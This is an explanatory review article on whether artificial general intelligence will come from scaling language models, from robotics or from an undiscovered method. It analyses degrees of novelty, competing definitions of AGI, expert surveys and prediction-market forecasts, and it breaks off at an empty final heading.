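# Will AGI Come from Scaling Language Models, from Robotics, or from a Method Not Yet Found?

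## What are the three routes, and what counts as a new one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers have three main views about what method will produce it. One group expects AGI to come from scaling large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scaling means giving these models more computing power, data and parameters while keeping the method much the same. Another group expects AGI to come from robots that learn from the physical world. A third group thinks AGI needs a method nobody has worked out yet.

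The method matters for predicting when AGI will arrive. Many forecasters measure how quickly today's models are improving and extend that trend into the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that these projections assume continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted by language models and checked by people. They call the dispute over scaling "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting", and say it is about both whether the present trend will continue and whether it leads to general intelligence at all. If AGI needs an ability that better coding doesn't bring, forecasters couldn't use the trend in coding skill to predict when AGI will arrive, even if that trend continued for ten years.

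Trends in AI progress might predict when AGI will arrive even if LLMs fall short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post, argues that if LLMs stall, the big laboratories will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress will then resume from the same point at the same rate. This assumes that one of those alternatives works. If nobody has yet thought of the missing method, the delay could be any length.

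### How today's systems work

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, many billions of them in the largest networks. To train one, engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, without ever writing the rules that the finished network follows.

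The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design under nearly all LLMs. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its main mechanism is attention. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with the key, another list of numbers, of every token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more that token contributes, with a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is the length of each list. In "Maria lent Tom her car because his had broken down", attention can link "his" to "Tom" however many words lie between them. During training, the network can do this for all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips and is a large part of why the design scaled so well.

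Pretraining is the first stage of making an LLM. The model goes through a very large body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the right token 90%, the error is 0.11; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help predict the next token, so a network with a low enough average error has learned a good deal of each.

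Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human ratings, which is how developers turned raw text predictors into chatbots. It can also come from a program if the task is one a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. These tasks need no human judge, so developers can run them in huge numbers.

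Models trained on checkable tasks tend to write out long working before they answer, including false starts and corrections. Researchers call this run-time reasoning, or test-time compute, because the extra computation happens when somebody uses the model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It keeps notes, calls tools such as a web browser, and restarts the model when an attempt fails. Long reasoning and a good harness can both raise performance a lot, but neither changes the model's weights, so whatever the model works out during a job is lost afterwards unless the harness saves it, usually as text.

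### Three routes that overlap

Language models have kept improving with greater size, more data and more training, and supporters of the scaling route see no reason for that to stop short of AGI. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) summarizes their view as the claim that current architectures may be enough, given more computing power, more data and refinements in training.

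The robotics route starts from embodiment, which means having a real or simulated body through which to sense and act. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) emphasizes a loop in which the robot observes, acts, gets feedback from the world and adjusts. An LLM alone has no such contact with the physical world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, partly because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, all have bodies. It adds that embodiment may not be sufficient. This leaves open the possibility that AGI also needs an idea not yet found, which building more robots would not supply.

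The third route is a method that nobody has yet formulated, so its supporters can't describe it and argue from what current systems lack. It is easy to confuse with proposals that already exist. Many people who say that AGI needs a "new paradigm" have a particular one in mind, and some of them are already building it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known critic of LLMs, has published a design. Forecasters have far less information about an unformulated method than about LeCun's proposal.

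In practice the routes overlap. Many robots now run on language models. An early example was Google DeepMind's RT-2 in 2023. Researchers took a network already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on robot data, in which a short string of tokens represented each arm movement. The same network could then produce text and control a robot. If a much larger descendant of RT-2 became the first AGI, supporters of scaling and supporters of robotics could both claim to have been right. Robotics also overlaps with the rival designs. Supporters of Chang's "world-model view" want to replace the core of today's systems with learned models of how an environment changes, and this view covers both digital and embodied environments. Robots benefit from scale too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that search and learning keep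 benefiting from more computation.

The routes overlap because their labels describe different things. "Robotics" refers to where a system gets its experience, while "scaling" and "a method not yet found" refer to how much the method has to change, which is a matter of degree.

### Five degrees of novelty

A scale of five steps covers the range from a bigger version of today's method to a method that nobody has formulated.

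1. The same method, larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 (2019) and nearly the same design.
2. A new training stage on the same architecture. OpenAI made ChatGPT (2022) by training an existing LLM further, partly on human ratings of its answers. The transformer underneath stayed as it was.
3. An LLM with major new parts. The usual example is lasting memory, perhaps through weights that go on changing in use, so that a system keeps on Friday what it learned on Monday. Chang proposes a different addition: a control layer that picks out relevant patterns from the LLM, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, records commitments, and decides when to assert, revise or refuse. Chang regards the LLM as necessary but insufficient.
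4. A different core that somebody has proposed but nobody has proved at scale. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, belongs here. It learns by observation to predict abstract descriptions of the world instead of the next token.
5. A method that nobody has formulated. This degree can have no present-day example, since anyone who described one would move it to degree 4. The past has to serve. In 2010 a forecaster could have expected "some better network for language", but could not have described a transformer.

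The current approach, which covers degrees 1 and 2, uses transformers with large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. A new approach, at degree 4 or 5, has a different core learning process or architecture. Degree 3 is disputed. Adding a notebook to a transformer hardly counts as a new approach, but a network that rewrites its own weights every day might well count.

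Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, instead sort advances by size into business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think that lasting memory needs a standard breakthrough and probably no paradigm shift. That would make it about as large an advance as the reasoning models, but it might require new parts, which the reasoning models did not. Nobody can classify the solution with confidence until somebody finds it. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested both that developers might train a model specially to learn within its context, which would be degree 2, and that they might update its weights along the way, which looks more like degree 3.

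Sarma and colleagues put everyone who thinks AGI needs more than scaling into one camp, the "paradigm shift advocates". The camp ranges from people who want targeted innovations, at the near end, to people who think current systems lack something fundamental, at the far end. They cite the same 2022 paper by LeCun at both ends, once for the JEPA proposal and once for the claim that today's systems have no world model. This is defensible because LeCun holds both views, and a single scale from "near" to "far" has no good place for someone who thinks current systems lack something fundamental and that he knows how to supply it.

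How much does the choice of line matter? Take a forecaster who gives the five degrees, in order, 10%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 15% as the step that AGI will turn out to need. (The numbers are invented.) Her answer to "does AGI need a new approach?" then depends on where "new" begins:

| "New" begins at | Probability that AGI needs something new |
|---|---|
| Degree 2, a new training stage | 90% |
| Degree 3, major new parts | 65% |
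| Degree 4, a different core | 35% |
| Degree 5, a method nobody has formulated | 15% |

Two people with exactly these beliefs could report 90% and 15% and appear to disagree violently.

### The reasoning models of 2024

Something close to this happened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the widely used reasoning models. It wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning.

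Some saw this as a continuation of the existing approach. The network was still a pretrained transformer, reinforcement learning was old, and researchers had been prompting LLMs to reason step by step since 2022. Chang writes that reasoning models keep "the same substrate", and that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces reshapes a model's patterns without adding the deliberate control that he thinks is missing.

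Others counted it as a landmark. Astral Codex Ten includes test-time compute in a short list of discoveries that led to modern LLMs, alongside the transformer and deep learning. Khoja and Hiscott use the first reasoning models as their standard for a breakthrough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the record-holders on its index of model capabilities as "reasoning" or "non-reasoning". GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126 and is labeled non-reasoning, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162 and is labeled reasoning. Epoch found the difference worth tracking, but the labels do not establish whether it is a difference of approach, and the 36-point gap between those two models also reflects three years of larger training runs.

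Reasoning models are degree 2 on the five-step scale, a new training stage on the same architecture. Whether that counts as a new approach can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster gave 70% to "AGI will come from the current approach" and another gave it 30%, and that the first AGI turns out to be a very large reasoning model. The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the judges decide that a reasoning model is the 2023 approach carried further, the first forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If they decide that it is a new approach, the scores swap.

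The meaning of "current approach" also changes over time. By 2026 nearly everyone includes long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which was not part of it in 2023. Each successful method is added once it becomes standard, so the claim that the current approach will suffice gets easier to satisfy every year. A forecast of this kind is only worth scoring if it gives a date ("the methods in use in 2026") and lists those methods.

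### Prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), probably gave the first clear statement of the contrast in November 2016. He called one possibility "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour although its builders have discovered nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would learn many details about design and training, but they would not encounter an "unknown unknown", a question that nobody had known to ask.

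He wrote this about seven months before the transformer paper, when the impressive systems were game-playing programs, and he expected a prosaic AGI with more than human ability to come from reinforcement learning. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at above 10% and saw no convincing argument against it. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required understanding how to think. He also guessed that somebody in 1990, if forced to describe concretely how AGI might work, could have put 10 to 20% on this same cluster of possibilities. His point was that if AGI might come from known methods, alignment researchers could start on its problems without waiting for a theory of intelligence.

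Christiano's rough test was whether someone can already write code that might work, given enough computing power and tuning. By that test, degrees 1 and 2 are clearly prosaic, and so is most of degree 3. Degree 4 is harder to classify. People can write the code for JEPA today, so it passes, but LeCun would say that its design embodies an idea about intelligence that LLMs lack. Only degree 5 fails. The line between prosaic and non-prosaic AGI is therefore higher on the scale than the line between the current approach and a new one. A reader who treats the two lines as the same will wrongly conclude that Christiano was predicting AGI from scaled-up language models, which did not exist when he proposed the test.

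### What counts as AGI

So far we have described different routes to AGI as if it had a single definition. The literature uses several, and the choice among them can favor one route before we consider any evidence.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quotes this definition in a post about whether AGI has already arrived. The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, basically met it, but Cotra and others disagreed. Sarma and colleagues note that much depends on which work is counted when judging "most". An LLM in a good harness could be enough if only computer work counts, but a system without robots is at a disadvantage if jobs like plumbing and nursing count too.

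Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" resolves that ambiguity in favour of software. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that its definition covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. The definition therefore gives robotics no special status as a route to AGI, but scaling language models may not be enough either, because the metacognitive tasks include learning new skills. Todd reports that even the DeepMind paper's 2025 update rated existing systems only as "emerging" AGI, one level below "competent".

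*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, which is matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to divide this into ten parts worth 10% each, and deliberately leaves out motor skills. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what is learned. The threshold for AGI is 100%, so a model without lasting memory could reach only 90%, however good it was at mathematics. The definition therefore requires lasting memory, as critics of pure scaling do. Memory storage accounted for only 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, while speed accounted for 7, and working memory, accurate recall and vision for 6 each. Those scores date from October 2025, and developers have released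 several stronger models since.

At the other extreme, *Physical AI* sets the goal of "Physical AGI", which must act reliably in the physical world as well as learn and reason, so a chatbot fails by definition. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, takes a middle position. Its AI capability indicators cover nine domains, two of which are manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other seven include language, creativity and social interaction.

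Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels and the Hendrycks definition did not, and neither did the view of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the selecting and scoring alone, and says that others would need to repeat it, but the pattern is plausible. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds a related weakness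 in definitions that count tasks: a system with enough narrow skills can nearly satisfy them while lacking whatever the definition was meant to capture. Such definitions suit the scaling route best, because larger models and more training have been good at adding skills. A definition like Chollet's suits any method that learns a lot from a few examples, and it leaves open which method that is.

Surveys of experts often avoid the term AGI and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but definitions of HLMI vary too. Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and in another as outperforming humans at every task. The second is a far higher bar and, read literally, includes physical tasks, so it requires robots as well as software. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for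 an even chance of HLMI was 2047. For "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same thing, it was 2116. Wording explains some but by no means all of the disagreement over AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

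## What do researchers and forecasters say when asked?

Most surveys of AI experts have been about when AGI will arrive. A few have also covered how it will be built, and users of prediction sites have made forecasts about that since at least 2020. Three-quarters of the researchers in one survey doubted that scaling today's approaches would produce AGI, while forecasters on one site gave a 95% chance that the first AGI would use deep learning, which includes today's approaches. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how the questions were worded and who chose to answer them.

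### The poll of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts between late 2012 and spring 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted responded (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Group | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
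| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |

The first group was mostly theorists, many of them critical of claims of easy progress. The second group, people who wanted the field to return to general intelligence as a goal, gave 42% of the responses. The most-cited authors gave 17%. Müller and Bostrom counted the answers of people in more than one group once for each group, and there were a few such people, so slightly fewer than 170 people took part.

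The questionnaire used the weaker sense of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires a machine to match people at most professions but not at every task. Respondents then chose the research approaches that "might contribute the most" to it, selecting as many as they liked from a list of 17 options.

| Option, in brief | Share choosing it | Approximate number of responses |
|---|---|---|
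| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Cognitive architectures (designs that join modules for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms taken from neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 |
| Methods that are completely unknown at present | 32.5% | 55 |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% | 49 |
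| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% | 49 |
| Unlisted methods that at least one researcher knows | 23.7% | 40 |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% | 4 |

The shares add up to 473.5%, so the average respondent chose between four and five options. The 32.5% who chose an unknown method, about 55 people, thought it might be among the largest contributors, usually alongside several known ones. They didn't necessarily think AGI needed an unknown method. Unknown methods received about 7% of all the choices (32.5 ÷ 473.5).

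The results for embodiment show how much a label can matter. "Embodied systems" got 34.9% and "robotics" got 4.1%, although a robot is the most familiar embodied system. Perhaps respondents saw embodiment as a scientific idea about intelligence and robotics as an application of it. Someone citing the poll on the robotics route could give very different impressions depending on which figure they chose.

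About 30 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven answered "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Anyone who thinks no method will ever contribute should have answered "never", so at least about 23 people either contradicted themselves or read the option differently, perhaps as "no single method will be enough".

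Müller and Bostrom did not put much weight on the list. They called it "an eclectic mix" and included it partly to make people think about what HLMI involves before they gave dates. They also wanted to know whether people who favoured certain approaches expected HLMI sooner or later than others, and found no relevant correlation. The lack of correlation is surprising, because someone waiting for an unknown discovery might be expected to give a later date than someone who thinks the tools already exist. But with nearly five choices per person, any one choice is weak evidence of what a respondent believed.

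The four groups also gave similar answers about approaches despite their different backgrounds, except on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI conference group chose and none of the most-cited authors did. This similarity makes it less likely that the overall result depends on the large share of AGI enthusiasts, but people who refused to take part might have answered differently. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed a random sample of 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether people like Dreyfus would have changed the result.

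### How the poll looks in hindsight

Nobody can fully judge the answers until HLMI exists, but they can be compared with the sources of progress since 2013. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of LLMs, came fourth, fifth and sixth in the poll, and fewer than 40% of respondents chose each of them. The top three, cognitive science, cognitive architectures and neuroscience, have contributed much less to today's leading systems. The timing of the poll may partly explain this. The first invitations went out in November 2012, weeks after a neural network had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field had hardly begun to react.

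The respondents who chose unknown methods were arguably right too, because the transformer did not yet exist. But the transformer is a neural network that developers train on large datasets with fast hardware, so it also supports the choices of neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware. A list that treats "neural networks" and "completely unknown" as separate options cannot represent a new design that uses familiar ingredients.

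Some earlier polls asked about only one route to AGI. Müller and Bostrom also released unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the organisers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 45 said it would take a hundred years or more, or would never happen. They may still be right about the brain, but developers built LLMs without that understanding, so the answers were a poor guide to what machines could do twenty years later.

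### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its members and the wider research community a more direct question. Its survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research, which 24 senior researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

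According to the report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This has become the most quoted figure in the debate over the route to AGI, but some who quote it have changed its meaning slightly. The Decoder, a news site, ran the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but "current AI approaches" also covers image and video models, game-playing systems and robots that learn by reinforcement. Respondents who doubted only LLMs might have answered differently from those who doubted all of these approaches.

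The 76% may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. The AAAI survey had a section for each of the report's topics, and respondents chose which ones to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the section on reasoning, 36% the section on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% the section on embodied AI. If the share for the AGI section was within that range, about 147 to 261 people answered it, and about 110 to 200 of them were sceptics.

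A sample of 147 is large enough if the people in it are typical, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The bigger worry is that sceptics may have been keener to answer. Suppose they were twice as likely as other people to fill in the AGI section. If p is the true share of sceptics in the community, their share among the answers would be 2p ÷ (2p + 1 − p), and setting this equal to 0.76 gives p = 0.61. The true share would be below half only if sceptics were more than about 3.2 times as likely to answer (0.76 ÷ 0.24). So a majority of this community probably doubted that scaling would be enough, though 76% may be too high.

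Respondents to the AAAI survey were mostly academics, but companies train the largest models. Academics have less to gain from defending scaling, and many of them work on methods that would become less important if scaling succeeded. Company researchers have the opposite incentive and know more about unreleased systems. A survey made up mostly of people at the large laboratories might have found a different majority, with its own bias.

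### Why 76% did not vote for an unknown method

Someone who thinks scaling will fail may still think the missing method already exists. On the five-step novelty scale, the AAAI answer is compatible with degree 3 (an LLM with major new parts), degree 4 (a different core that somebody has proposed) and degree 5 (a method nobody has formulated). It might also be compatible with degree 2 (a new training stage) if the respondent took "scaling up" to mean only making models larger.

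Many respondents to the same survey appear to have had a known method in mind. Symbolic AI, the oldest tradition in the field, represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules and draws conclusions by logic or search. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or below. Most of these people were presumably thinking of combining symbolic methods with learning, since 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important. Such a combination would be degree 3 or 4 on the scale.

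This result is also limited because the question was about reasoning, which is only part of AGI, and came in the section that just over 55% of respondents answered. The 61.8% represents about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear what they meant by "symbolic". When AAAI asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, only 23.7% chose using a formal system and solver, and only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness. Some respondents who wanted a system to be half symbolic apparently did not want it to reason by formal proof.

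The reasoning chapter also lists as an open problem whether AGI-level reasoning will require breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic reasoning. This question comes much closer to asking about an undiscovered method, but the chapter reports no survey answers to it.

In the embodiment section of AAAI's survey, 75% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. When asked whether embodied AI research needed robotics or could use simulated worlds, 52% called robotics useful and 20%, roughly 30 people, called it essential. These answers are weak evidence for the robotics route. AAAI warns that respondents chose whether to answer the section, and 74% of them said the topic was relevant to their own research. A topic can also be important for research without being necessary for AGI.

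OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only about six months before AAAI published the report, so many respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs. Models have improved quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) starts from a best model in April 2026 that could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. Anyone who had ruled out that much progress from current methods was wrong, but a respondent could have expected it and still doubted that it would lead to AGI. Members of the AAAI team returned to the subject in a video discussion presented in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (December 2025), but their discussion does not show whether the wider community has changed its mind.

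### Surveys about dates leave the route open

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one of the largest surveys, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their median date for HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in the 2022 survey of 738 researchers. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The change suggests that many researchers had become more impressed by language models, but it does not show how many thought such models would be enough to reach HLMI. Some might have predicted an earlier date because progress was attracting money that would also pay for new methods.

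Sandkühler and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Sarma and colleagues raise a different concern, that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. Similar response rates don't rule this out. If optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, a survey that every AI researcher answered would still lean towards optimism.

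The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. These answers concern the speed of progress, not the method, so two experts could both say 2030 even if one expected a larger transformer and the other expected a new kind of network.

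Even on capabilities, the experts differ widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the same institute on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower. A median would hide most of that disagreement, as would probably a median answer about the route to AGI.

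### A wager on the transformer

In a well-known disagreement about architecture, Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, that transformer-like models will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, Rush explained that he had become interested in S4, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward, whereas a transformer compares tokens with one another. He also wanted to support the idea that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new.

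As early as October 2022, he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." While preparing a talk on five years of changes in transformers, he had concluded that nothing important was different in the core design and that all the innovation had been in datasets, pretraining and various extensions. He also thought that the cost of very large models made their builders conservative, because they had to plan years ahead. He thought chip makers would then design hardware for transformers, which would make transformers more dominant and alternatives harder to explore.

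Given Rush's explanation, a better architecture could exist on 1 January 2027 and still lose to transformers because nobody had paid to train it at full size. A win for Frankle would show that transformers had kept their lead in practice, but not that they could reach AGI.

Users of two forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, have estimated the probability of the same outcome. Manifold users bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Metaculus users enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* tracks the wager itself, and Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) has almost the same wording.

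| Date | Site | Participants | Probability that transformers lead on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 13 | 72% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 16 | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 126 | 56% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 19 | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 129 | 64% |

Metaculus and Manifold are 34 percentage points apart on nearly the same question, which is odd. If transformers are still ahead on the date, the latest Metaculus figure gets a Brier score of (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 and the latest Manifold figure gets (0.64 − 1)² = 0.13 (lower is better). If they are not, the scores are 0.96 and 0.41, so Metaculus would do far worse. Manifold also seems to offer an easy profit, because anyone who believed the 98% could buy "yes" at 64% in April 2026 and expect to gain about 53% in less than nine months (0.98 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.53).

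The profit is in play money, so few people may care enough to collect it. Some traders may also have been unsure how the bet would be judged. One asked about hybrids that combine attention with other mechanisms. Another asked about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A trader who had talked to Rush reported that these would count as transformers if the parts were transformers. Rush himself was unsure in 2022 how to count a model that was built from transformer blocks but produced its output by gradually removing noise (a diffusion model). He said he would have to ask Frankle.

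One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers for a different reason. The trader had come to expect that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and concentrate on better reinforcement learning. That is a forecast of progress at degree 2, and it could come true whether or not degree 2 is enough for AGI.

Older questions show a similar gap between the sites. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) stood at 90% with 65 forecasters before it closed in December 2025. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 68% with 55 traders in December 2024. The Manifold question required a replacement at least as different from transformers as transformers are from the recurrent networks that came before them, and unclear cases would count in favor of transformers. These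 rules should have raised the probability for transformers, yet it was lower than on Metaculus, so differences between the two groups of users, or in their incentives, must account for some of the gap.

### Markets on the first AGI

Other questions are about AGI itself, and they vary in how broadly they define the method. The broadest is Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which includes transformers and most of their proposed replacements. In about October 2024, the median of 267 forecasters was 95% and the mean was 84.8%. The mean was lower because a minority gave much lower numbers. For example, if 88% of forecasters said 95% and the other 12% said 10%, the median and mean would be exactly these.

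A narrower question is Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 44% on 23 February 2026. It had been at 51% three weeks earlier. A hybrid counts as a transformer if attention does more than half the work of combining information across the input, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. If that is unclear, the developer's own description decides the matter, so the result could depend on marketing. For a robotic AGI, eight traders gave a transformer-like design 29% in June 2025, in Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*

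Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* offers a choice of four answers. On 9 May 2026 they stood as follows:

| Answer, in brief | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes, transformers scale the best | 7% |
| No, but transformers are still key and the breakthroughs build on them | 50% |
| No, but the new technology is still a large foundation model, such as Mamba or diffusion | 5% |
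| No, a paradigm shift is needed, for example JEPA | 38% |

This market gave 93% to "no", but it also gave 57% to transformers having a central place in AGI. Only nine people had traded, with a total volume of 127 units of play money, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The division into four answers is more useful than the figures because it separates adding to the transformer from replacing it. The last answer, at 38%, covers both degree 4, which includes its example, LeCun's existing JEPA proposal, and degree 5, an unknown method. The market doesn't show how to divide the 38% between them.

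Forecasters disagree about what counts as a new architecture even when a question has detailed rules. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* was at 28% with 22 traders on 9 May 2026. The rules require that, by the end of 2026, a model differ meaningfully from today's transformers, be significantly better in some important way, and roughly match them at most tasks. An account that another trader addressed as "Claude" put the chance at 75% because it judged that Mamba-3, a state-space model, already met the conditions. The other trader told it to check the criteria again.

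A participant then asked whether continual learning, in which a model permanently retains what it learns during use, would count. The market's creator answered that it was largely independent of the criteria, although achieving it might require a new architecture. A transformer that learned permanently from experience could therefore be a major step towards AGI while the market still resolved "no", so the 28% doesn't cover every possible breakthrough.

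### What Hassabis, Tworek and Sutskever expect

The creator of the four-answer market based it on remarks by two researchers. Jerry Tworek ran a team on reasoning models at OpenAI and was in the core group behind o1 and o3. According to Manifold, he said in an interview about leaving the company that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology of their kind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, possibly in continual learning, long-term memory, or reasoning and planning. He doesn't think LLMs are a dead end and expects large foundation models to be a key component of the final system. He has also given a 50% chance of AGI within the decade.

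These two views may be compatible, although the market's page contrasts them. Both men think that something beyond the present transformer is coming. Hassabis adds that large foundation models will survive as part of it, which Tworek doesn't address in his remark. They disagree only if Tworek expects the replacement to keep nothing of today's foundation models. The breakthroughs Hassabis describes fit degree 3 best, although one of them might need only a new training stage, which would be degree 2.

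Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has said the field is returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. This is also a claim that more computing power will not be enough by itself. It leaves open whether the research will extend the transformer, develop an existing rival or find something new, so it could fit any degree from 2 to 5.

These researchers know the leading systems far better than most people who answer surveys, but they also run or have left companies that compete for money and staff. The head of a large laboratory has reason to say that its models are most of the way to AGI, and the founder of a new one has reason to say that the field is open again. These incentives do not make them wrong, but the opinions of three prominent people cannot replace a survey.

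### Which answers really conflict

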